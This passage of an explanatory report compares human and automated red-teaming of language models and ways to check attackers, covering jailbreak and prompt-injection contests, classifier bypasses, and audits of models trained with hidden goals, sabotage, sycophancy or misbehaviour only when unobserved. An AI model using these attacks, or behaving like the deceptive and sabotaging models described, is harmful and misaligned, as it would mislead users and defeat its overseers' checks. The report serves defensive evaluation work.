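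The missed replies can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model gives harmful replies only 7% of the time, but the first judge catches 90% of them because they are more obvious. Its measured rate is 6.3%, so it looks slightly less safe than the first model. Franco acknowledges that the study's rates are lower bounds because of the missed replies. The tree-search test of Fable 5.1 also used a different first judge, so the share of missed replies may differ between models.

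Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by having a separate judge grade every reply, whether or not the attack had seemed to work. During the attacks, each attacker acted as its own judge, and in a separate test they replaced it in that role with better judges. A better judge was more likely to pick an attacker's best attempt, but the share of requests for which any of the 25 attempts succeeded hardly changed.

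## How human and other outside attackers compare

People are the most obvious outside attackers, but they have habits and blind spots too. A fair comparison between people and machines would give both the same defender, access, time and judge. None of the comparisons below does all of that, so the setup of each one matters.

### Professional red-teamers in 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024), an early study, compared experienced human red-teamers with six automated attacks and found that the humans did better. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because both models and automated attackers have improved a great deal since.

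Human red-teamers and automated attacks both tried to get 240 harmful behaviours from versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. Up to three people tried each behaviour separately in an ordinary chat window, with at most 30 minutes each. The automated attacks ran with default settings, and two of them used the model's weights, which the people could not access. A human attack counted only if the red-teamer, a reviewer and GPT-4o all agreed that it had worked. GPT-4o also screened the automated attacks before people reviewed them.

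On the three defences that both people and automated attacks were tested against, people's success rate across behaviours was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. People also succeeded on 70% of behaviours against a fourth defence, Cygnet, whose developers had reported no successes for automated attacks. Those earlier tests used a different set-up, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, automated tests can apparently rank two defences in the wrong order, because Cygnet had looked more robust than a defence called RR under automated attack, but people broke Cygnet more often than RR.

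The study can't show how much of the human attackers' lead came from their being human, because they could hold a conversation while the automated attacks had to fit into one message. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks of these behaviours took more than one turn. Automated attackers such as X-Teaming can now hold conversations too.

### A crowd and a search program against the same defences

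A later study comes closer to a fair comparison. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A fixed test can be misleading, because a standard prompt injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but an automated search found one that worked in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence.

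The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and a top prize of $8,000. In 29 scenarios, the contestants and the search program attacked the same model with the same defence. The contestants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The search program saw the agent's output and, for some defences, the confidence score of the filter it was trying to pass. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, and human judges settled appeals in the contest.

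At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. But this compares many people's separate attempts at each scenario with a single run of the search. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would help the search significantly.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is therefore good evidence that a large group of people can find failures that one automated run misses, but not that a typical contestant is a better attacker than the search.

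The contest's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. Contestants succeeded more often against five of six models when a filter called PromptGuard was added. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, their success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that blocks suspicious text should not make a model easier to attack. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or contestants reused what they had learned from one version when they attacked the other.

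The search program also provides some evidence about related attackers, because it used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks. With no added defence, it succeeded in 100% of cases against both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, with medians of 13 and 14 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 75% of cases, with a median of 58 queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not visibly easier or harder for it to attack than Llama, though differences in the defenders' robustness could hide a modest effect of being related.

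### Where automation came out ahead

The main result in favour of automation comes from Dreadnode, which develops automated red-teaming tools. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, the company's public site for practising attacks on AI systems. The site's 30 language-model challenges mostly involve getting a protected chatbot to reveal a secret. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand.

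The judging was unusually reliable because a program could check whether an attacker had obtained the secret. Both groups faced the same challenges with no fixed time limit, although the company replaced the models behind some challenges during the study.

However, this compared people who wrote scripts with people who didn't, and every attacker involved a person. Of the 347 cases that counted as automated, 187 combined scripts with work by hand, and these succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for scripts alone. Participants also chose their own approach, so the script-writers may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers had to infer who was using a script, partly from the number and speed of requests, so persistent users were more likely to be counted as automated.

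Automated sessions averaged about 473 attempts, compared with eight for manual sessions. This may explain much of the difference in success, though being able to make hundreds of attempts with little effort is a real advantage of automation. In one case, a script obtained the secret only on its 614th request, and few people would have continued that long. But when people succeeded by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues caution that people have little reason to write a script for a challenge they can solve in a few minutes.

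*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an automated attack that got past safeguards people had mostly failed to break in thousands of hours of testing.

### A public competition in prompt injection

The largest source of recent human attacks is the contest whose scenarios OpenAI reused for GPT-Red. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a graphical interface.

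Contestants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. They could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to make the agent take. They saw the agent's response after each attempt and could revise their attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They did not know which model they were attacking.

To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model scored the message. Requiring concealment makes the contest more realistic than most tests, because a user who notices the problem may be able to limit the damage.

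The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so there is no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rarely true.

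| Model the attacks had originally beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% against Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% against weaker models |

The first row covers only 44 attacks, but it suggests that other models share most of the most robust model's failures. A developer could therefore learn about its own model from attacks on a competitor's. The second row may show a weakness that Anthropic's models share, since attacks on any other company's model worked at most 10% of the time on Opus 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 was also among the hardest models to beat, and attacks on hard targets generally transferred better.

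Some attacks would have transferred between models even if the models shared no weaknesses, because contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another. The transfer results could also understate shared weaknesses, because models respond partly at random. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had worked on before.

### Why totals are not enough

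Two attackers with similar success rates can find nearly the same failures or quite different ones. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the best contestant succeeded in 75% of the scenarios and the search program in 69%. At least one of the two could have succeeded in anywhere from 75% to 100% of the scenarios. If the figure was 75%, the search would have shown a developer who had already hired the contestant no additional scenarios where an attack worked.

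The overlap between two attackers' findings also helps a developer estimate how many failures remain. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. Suppose two attackers each find 40 failures, and 20 of them are the same. Together they have found 60. If they search independently, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 20 = 80, so about 20 failures remain. If 32 are the same, the estimated total is 50, and only about two remain. But if both attackers tend to miss the same failures, the overlap is too large and the estimate of what remains is too low.

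None of the studies compared here directly reports which targets both people and machines could beat. For two of them, other results let us work out which targets each could beat.

| Study | Both sides succeeded | Only people working by hand | Only automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 29 scenarios | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Mulla and colleagues, 30 challenges | 27 | 1 | 2 |

The first row follows from contestants beating every scenario, which left none that only the search could beat. The nine scenarios that only people beat are the best evidence here that human attackers add something, though the comparison rests on a single automated run.

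The exceptions in the second row are based on very few people. About two participants used automation on the challenge that only manual attackers solved. Only automation solved two other challenges. About four people tried one of these by hand, though the paper also mentions a manual solving time for it, which contradicts its table. About 17 people tried the other by hand and none succeeded, which is stronger evidence for automation.

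Both rows are also too coarse to settle the question. A scenario specifies the attacker's goal and where the attack takes place, but there may be several ways to succeed. If a person and a program beat the same scenario by exploiting different weaknesses, fixing one would leave the other open. Researchers would need to record the type of failure as well as the target.

The prompt-injection competition offers a little evidence about whether human attackers and GPT-Red find the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the contestants' attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, writing text that imitates the defender's reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. GPT-Red also learned to do this. One shared type of attack doesn't show how much the contestants' other discoveries overlapped with GPT-Red's, and OpenAI reported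 only success rates when it compared them.

The organisers chose the targets in all these studies, so even complete figures for overlap would not cover harms outside their lists. Gaikwad describes this coverage gap.

### Live attacks on a model hardened by self-play

No published study from 2026 appears to have run the most important test for self-testing. In that test, people and unrelated models would attack a defender that has already trained against a related attacker, and all of them could adapt their attacks.

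The closest evidence comes from Wallace and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.6 by replaying recorded human attacks. The competition's transfer results show how little such a test can reveal. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every recorded attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL, yet contestants who could attack Opus 4.5 directly beat it in 13 scenarios. GPT-5.6 could likewise resist every recorded attack and still have similar weaknesses that a live attacker could exploit.

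The results also depend on which recorded attacks are used. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and offered to run tests on the full benchmark. If OpenAI used only the attacks it received, its test left out the ones that had succeeded against Claude, which transferred best to other models.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about fixed tests. The company tested 13 models as agents in two ways. In the first test, each model continued a prewritten scene from a point where it could take a harmful action. Eight of the models never did so, which meant the test could not distinguish between them. In the second test, another language model played a malicious user and adapted its requests over up to 15 turns. The same eight models complied in 4% to 37% of runs. Adaptation may not explain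 the whole difference, because the two tests used different scenarios and the second could count a single step towards the harmful goal as a failure.

### Contest entrants and real attackers

In some respects, people who enter a contest are a better guide to what criminals would do than a copy of the defender is, because they bring their own ideas and don't share the defender's training. But, like GPT-Red, they get information about the target that a criminal would first have to discover.

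Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack, and say that the results do not measure how often attacks happen. The upper-bound claim is too strong for a determined attacker. An average over entrants of mixed ability is little evidence of what the best of them could do with more time, and the contest did not allow attackers to follow up over several turns.

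Skill varied widely in all the public exercises. On Crucible, 41% of users never solved a challenge, and one person made more than a sixth of the attempts. The prompt-injection competition produced five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of those groups each came from one person. The largest group consisted of variations on one template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person hadn't entered, those models might have looked safer. A criminal group needs only one such person to find an attack, which it can then sell or share.

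An attacker's knowledge of the subject can matter as well as their skill at attacking. Li and colleagues also had red-teamers try to recover dangerous biological knowledge from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to make progress within the 30-minute limit, so the researchers removed it and ended the exercise after 240 hours of work. The red-teamers still did better than the automated attacks, but they succeeded less often than in the other tests. A hostile specialist might do better, or might recognise a dangerous answer that these testers would miss.

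Entrants and real attackers also have different incentives. Nasr and colleagues gave higher scores to shorter attacks, but a fraudster has no reason to care about length if a long email works. Entrants also risk nothing by failing, whereas a real attacker who fails repeatedly might lose an account or be investigated.

None of these studies compares its attackers with people who misused an AI system in practice. Dziemian and colleagues cite researchers who have demonstrated indirect prompt injections against products in use. Those demonstrations show that the attacks are possible outside a contest, but not how often criminals attempt them or whether they use the same methods. To find out, researchers would need records of actual misuse, including failed attempts. They could then check which of those attacks a related attacker, an unrelated model and a group of contestants had each found beforehand.

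## Checks that make up for part of the weakness

Until researchers have such records, developers can check a related attacker in other ways. They can test it against unfamiliar models, plant flaws for it to find, compare its findings with another attacker's, add real attacks to its training, or let outsiders test the defender.

### Cross-play with outside models

A defender's training score can rise because the defender has improved or because its attacker has stopped finding new attacks. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), Pahwa, Ge and colleagues trained some models to hide security weaknesses in code and others to detect them. To see whether the detectors had really improved, the researchers also tested them against older opponents and an outside attacker.

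A full cross-play test pairs every attacker with every defender. The developer freezes all the models and gives each pair the same goals, number of attempts and judge. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Attacker | Against A's model | Against B's model | Against C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from A's model | 5% | 25% | 27% |
| Model from developer D | 20% | 23% | 25% |
| Human testers | 24% | 27% | 29% |

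Against A's model, A's own attacker succeeds 5% of the time and the outside attackers 20% to 24%. The gap could mean that A's model and its attacker share a blind spot, or just that the attacker is weak. We can rule out a weak attacker only by looking at the results against other defenders, where A's attacker does about as well as the outside attackers.

The table also shows roughly how large the effect is. The outsiders average 26% against B's and C's models and 22% against A's, so A's model is about 4 percentage points harder to attack. A's attacker also averages 26% against B's and C's models, so we would expect it to reach about 22% against A's, but it falls 17 points short of that.

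If A's attacker had instead succeeded 7% of the time against B's model and 9% against C's, we would expect about 4% against A's. The 5% would then be a sign of a weak attacker, not of relatedness.

Small tests can't support this kind of conclusion. With 20 attempts per pair, the 17-point shortfall would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 120 attempts per pair, it would be about 3.5 times its standard error.

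A large shortfall still doesn't prove that relatedness is the cause. If A's model trained on attacks from this attacker, it may have learned to recognise them, as GPT-5.6 may have done with GPT-Red's. To separate the two explanations, a developer could build a new attacker from the same base model and keep its attacks out of the defender's training. If the new attacker also does unusually badly against A's model, relatedness becomes a more likely cause.

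Defenders can overfit to familiar opponents even in simple games. In *PoolFlip* (2025), a simulated cyber-defence game, training a defender against one opponent after another made it less successful against new ones. For language models, La Malfa and colleagues used cross-play to show that separate adapters produced stronger attackers than shared weights. Every attacker and defender was a Qwen2.5 model, so the test couldn't show how an attacker from another model family would compare.

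Cross-play can't reveal a failure that every attacker in the table misses. It also covers only the goals the developer chose for the test.

### Planting flaws for the attacker to find

Cross-play compares attackers with one another, but it doesn't show what share of a model's flaws any of them finds. A developer can measure that by planting flaws and counting how many the attacker finds. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes the same idea in software security, where a company adds vulnerabilities to its code to measure how well its testers find them.

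If an attacker finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. That is too wide to distinguish a mediocre attacker from a good one. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 50% to 70%.

A fair test needs some preparation:

1. People who won't run the attacker choose the flaws and keep them secret from those who will.
2. They train each flaw into a separate copy of the model and confirm that the copy really has it.
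3. They add some unmodified copies, so that they can count false alarms.
4. The attacker searches every copy with its usual tools and budget.
5. A person compares its reports with the list of planted flaws.

Separate copies matter because a model may stop searching after finding a few flaws. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of vulnerabilities when each file contained one, but only 39% when each contained nine. Putting all 20 flaws in one copy could make the attacker look worse than it is.

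Several experiments have tested automated auditors on planted behaviours. An auditor resembles a red-teaming attacker but searches for any hidden or unwanted behaviour, so its target is less specific. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it stuck with an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

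Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of at least one success. If the researchers combined more than four runs, either the runs tended to miss the same thing or combining the agents' findings lost some correct answers.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

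With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied text openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the success rate, partly because the agent followed false leads. Even with the best tool and by this lenient standard, the agent missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the auditing process that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and included two benign versions. Petri, the automated auditor, produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who then read some of the most suspicious conversations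 correctly identified all five models within two hours.

Petri had drawn out sabotage from all three saboteurs and nearly always flagged it in its notes on individual conversations. But it left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. An attacker can therefore find a failure without the developer learning of it. A person can remedy this with little work by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

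Three saboteurs are too few to give a useful detection rate, since catching one out of three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Treutlein and colleagues also made the task easier by not training the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

A detection rate for planted flaws is useful only if the attacker finds natural flaws about as often. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged in ordinary training, because narrow training on one behaviour can leave recognisable traces.

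Their results also show that the agent's success depends heavily on how the behaviours are planted. The same 14 behaviours were planted in two ways. When models were trained on documents describing a behaviour, and then with the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions, the agent identified the behaviour 51.3% of the time, averaged across tools. When models were trained on example conversations, and then with the stronger method, the rate fell to 22.2%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the agent's rate for flaws that arise naturally.

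Evidence from programming suggests that planted faults differ from natural ones. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had planted in correct programs and bugs from language models' failed attempts at the same tasks. When GPT-5.2, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model could see the results of the failed tests, they fixed 68% to 81% of the planted bugs but only 45% to 50% of the bugs from failed attempts. Fixing bugs is different from finding them, but a test with only planted bugs would have made these models look much better.

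A planted flaw can also be missing or too well hidden. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that only seven of 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller Qwen model clearly showed the behaviour on their label. If five of a developer's 20 planted flaws were missing, an attacker that found 12 would have a detection rate of 80% (12 of 15), not 60% (12 of 20).

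Kane and colleagues also trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. Ten kinds of attack produced the hidden behaviour no more often in these models than in harmless control models. Attacks that don't include the trigger may therefore fail to distinguish a flawed model from a sound one.

One check can test for a suspected behaviour without the trigger that sets it off. It involves training a small share of a model's weights, or of an adapter's, on plain examples of the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form learns it with less training than one that doesn't.

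This also worked on natural flaws. Other researchers had used a large automated search for prompts to discover that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. Training 5% of an adapter's weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. For two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. The method requires permission to fine-tune the model and a good guess about what to look for. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

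Shared blind spots can return when related models plant the flaws and search for them. In AuditBench, one Claude model wrote the example conversations and another did the searching. If a whole model line overlooks some kind of flaw, its models are unlikely to plant one. Specialists and outside researchers should therefore supply at least some of the flaws.

A low detection rate on planted flaws is more informative than a high one. If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, an attacker that finds 60% of the planted flaws probably finds a smaller share of the natural ones. But an attacker that finds every planted flaw may still miss natural flaws of a different kind.

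### Estimating how many flaws remain

Developers can estimate the number of natural flaws without planting any, by applying the ecologists' method to the overlap between what two attackers find. If each attacker finds 40 flaws and 32 are the same, the estimated total is 50, as in the earlier example. If only 16 are the same, the estimate is 40 × 40 / 16 = 100. Together the attackers have found 64 different flaws, so about 36 remain.

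One attacker's discoveries serve as a test for the other. If each attacker finds 40 flaws and 16 of them are the same, the second attacker has found 40% of the flaws the first one found. If it finds all other flaws at the same rate, its 40 discoveries are about 40% of the total, so there are about 100 flaws. Chance alone gives this estimate a 95% range of roughly 70 to 125.

The method assumes that the two attackers' discoveries are independent. For related attackers they probably aren't, and the size of the resulting error depends on the covariance between their chances of success. Let N be the true number of flaws, and let a and b be the two attackers' chances of finding a given flaw. On average, the estimate is close to:

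N × E[a] × E[b] / (E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b))

A positive covariance makes the denominator larger and the estimate too low. The hypothetical attacker from earlier, which found each of 80 easy flaws with probability 0.9 and each of 20 hard ones with probability 0.05, shows how large this error can be. The table compares running that attacker twice with running it once alongside an outsider that finds 30% of the easy flaws and 50% of the hard ones.

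| Attackers | Flaws found | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related attacker, run twice | 81 | 1 | 19 |
| Related attacker and outsider | 85 | 27 | 15 |

Running the related attacker twice would suggest that the model has almost no flaws. Pairing it with the outsider gives too high an estimate of the number of flaws, because the two attackers are good at different things and find fewer of the same flaws than chance would predict. A developer who would rather overestimate the number of flaws than underestimate it should therefore choose attackers with different strengths.

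Giving an agent different information can also change its strengths, even when the underlying model stays the same. AuditBench tested an agent based on the same Claude model with and without summaries of Petri's conversations. The summaries lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, but they also changed which behaviours it found. With them, the agent identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64, down from 60.

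Both attackers have to search the same version of the defender. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a software company doing this by waiting to fix the flaws one team finds until another team has searched. The estimate is less useful if the developer changes the system quickly, because each change can add new flaws.

The developer also has to decide when two attacks exploit the same flaw. Counting every rewording as a separate flaw makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Grouping attacks too broadly, for example by treating all prompt injections in email as one flaw, has the opposite effect. Whichever rule the developer uses, the estimate covers only flaws that at least one attacker could have found.

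### Anchoring self-play in real data

Planted flaws and overlap estimates measure what an attacker misses but don't improve the attacker. *Anchoring* adds real examples to self-play training and is meant to keep the attacker from drifting towards attacks that beat its training partner but that nobody would use.

The clearest evidence comes from code repair, where Choi and colleagues trained one Qwen model to plant bugs in working programs and then fix them. The rewards came from unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right results. These tests can show that a program is broken, but not whether a programmer would make that mistake. As training continued, the model got better at fixing its own bugs but eventually got worse at fixing more realistic ones.

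Choi and colleagues made two changes. They sometimes replaced the model's own bug with one from a collection of 900 reference bugs, and they rewarded the model for planting bugs that resembled those in the collection. The table gives the percentage of bugs the model fixed after training.

| Source of the bugs | Ordinary self-play | Anchored, all sources | Anchored, people's bugs only |
|---|---|---|---|
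| Planted by people | 63.7 | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Made by a model, then edited by people | 31.5 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| Made by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7 | 21.3 | 11.8 |
| Made by gpt-oss-20b | 12.6 | 21.3 | 11.0 |
| Average | 29.1 | 36.1 | 32.0 |

(The paper gives the last average as 34.4%, apparently because it swapped two figures.)

The original model fixed 25.8% on average, so anchoring more than tripled the gain from self-play. But most of the improvement was on bugs made by models. On bugs planted by people, the gain from using all the sources was 1.3 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 127 test tasks, and could easily be chance.

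Both changes were necessary. Adding only the reference bugs raised the average to just 29.5%, and adding only the similarity reward raised it to 30.9%. As few as 50 reference bugs helped. The benefit also appeared when the two roles had separate weights, so training the roles separately doesn't seem to remove the need for anchoring.

For red teaming, a developer could collect attacks from contests, bug bounties and reports of misuse. The developer should train the defender directly on some of these attacks, and could use others to reward the attacker for producing similar ones. The results for bugs made by people suggest that the collection should resemble the attacks the developer is most worried about.

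The developer has to keep some real attacks out of training to use as a test, and should keep all of one person's attacks on the same side of that split. In the prompt-injection competition, individual contestants produced large groups of nearly identical attacks. If half of such a group goes into training, success against the other half is weak evidence of how the defender would handle someone else's ideas.

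Anchoring also discourages the attacker from inventing new attacks, because it rewards resemblance to known ones. This drawback matters less in code repair than in red teaming. Beutel and colleagues rewarded their attacker for variety, and a developer who combines both rewards will have to balance them. Python functions are also very different from conversations with a chatbot, so the benefit may not be the same size in red teaming.

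### Testing by outsiders

A developer can also let outsiders test the defender with their own attackers, judges and ideas about what could go wrong. Rival companies, governments and the public have all run such tests, with different kinds of access.

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company used the other's ordinary API, with some external safety filters relaxed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 invented scenarios and played the user, and the ordinary Claude Opus 4 scored most of the tested models' behaviour.

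GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including help with planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged it. A simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and some eventually encouraged users who appeared to have delusions. Anthropic's own models had this problem too, and Bowman and colleagues say OpenAI's tests also helped Anthropic learn about its models' limitations.

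In the exchange, the attacker and judge were Claude models, unrelated to the OpenAI models they tested. For comparison, Anthropic ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which come from the same model line as the attacker and judge. The judge usually was not told which model it was scoring, but it could still have favored Claude's style or applied the same standard of harmlessness as the Claude models it scored.

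Bowman and colleagues avoid precise comparisons between the companies, partly because they had more access to their own models and more experience with them. They had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and the scores depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. The models were already public, so the exchange could not prevent their release with these problems, but it was useful for finding kinds of behaviour that each company could then look for on its own.

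Government testers had much deeper access to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a separate system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI. The testers found that some false claims in a prompt, such as that a human had already reviewed it, could bypass the classifiers completely. They also found attacks that disguised harmful text or split it up, and built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a *universal* one, which works for many harmful requests.

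Anthropic fixed some of these problems individually, but one universal jailbreak led it to redesign the safeguards. An attack success rate doesn't fully measure how useful such a finding is.

The testers received early versions of the classifiers, models with different levels of protection, and internal documents that included known weaknesses. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Because they could start with an unprotected model, they could develop an attack in stages and check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Anthropic says this access and regular contact with its engineers helped the testers find more complex problems.

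Few criminals would have this much help, so we can learn little from the results about how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Anthropic's account also omits success rates and the number of failed attempts. Governments have expertise in areas such as intelligence and cybersecurity that AI companies may lack, but they may not look for harms outside national security.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid failure they report. It requires much less access, since participants may need only a working system, permission to attack it and a way to submit their results. Anthropic says that bounties attract many varied reports from a wide range of people, while expert teams are better suited to subtle attacks that require technical knowledge. Participants in OpenAI's public red-teaming contest for gpt-oss-20b, which also offered rewards, found the forged-reasoning attack that GPT-Red had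 found separately.

Bounties and similar programmes are hard to use as measurements because people usually report only their successes, so a week of failed attempts may go unreported. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's system, shows how a developer can at least estimate how much effort participants put in. The researchers divided participants' activity into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person was active, and chose the block length that best matched the hours people reported in a survey. They caution that people may have overstated their hours.

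Thousands of hours of human red-teaming can miss a serious failure, as UK AISI's automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* showed. People and automated attackers have different weaknesses, so a developer that can afford both should use both.

### What a red-teaming report should state

Readers can judge how much weight to give a result only if they know how the developer produced it. A report should state:

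- **The origins of the attacker, defender and judge.** This means the developer, base model and any shared training data for each. The account of the Anthropic–OpenAI exchange makes it clear that Claude models filled the roles of attacker and judge.
- **The threat model.** The report should list the attacker's goals, what it could see and change, and what counted as success. It should also state which languages, uses and kinds of harm the test left out.
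- **Access.** Readers need to know whether the attacker could see filter scores, private reasoning or weights, and which safeguards were active. Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish attacks developed on the target itself from attacks developed on another model and then transferred.
- **The budget.** For machines this includes computing power and the number of runs, and for people it includes hours and how the developer estimated them.
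- **Attempts.** The report should give the number of attempts per goal and explain how they were combined. A rate for single attempts and a rate for the best of 100 need separate labels.
- **Judge error.** *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has experts check a sample of reported failures for false positives. They should also check replies that the judge passed. If experts find four harmful replies in a random sample of 200 from 10,000 that passed, the judge has probably missed about 200, although the true number could be anywhere from about 55 to 500.
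- **Distinct failures.** A thousand successes with one template may be a single failure. The same paper counts unique failures that the researchers have confirmed, checks whether each can be reproduced, and measures how far it differs from known attacks.
- **Links to training.** The report should state whether the attacker used in the test, or an earlier version of it, also supplied attacks for training the defender. If it did, the report should give results for an attacker that did not, with the same goals and number of attempts.
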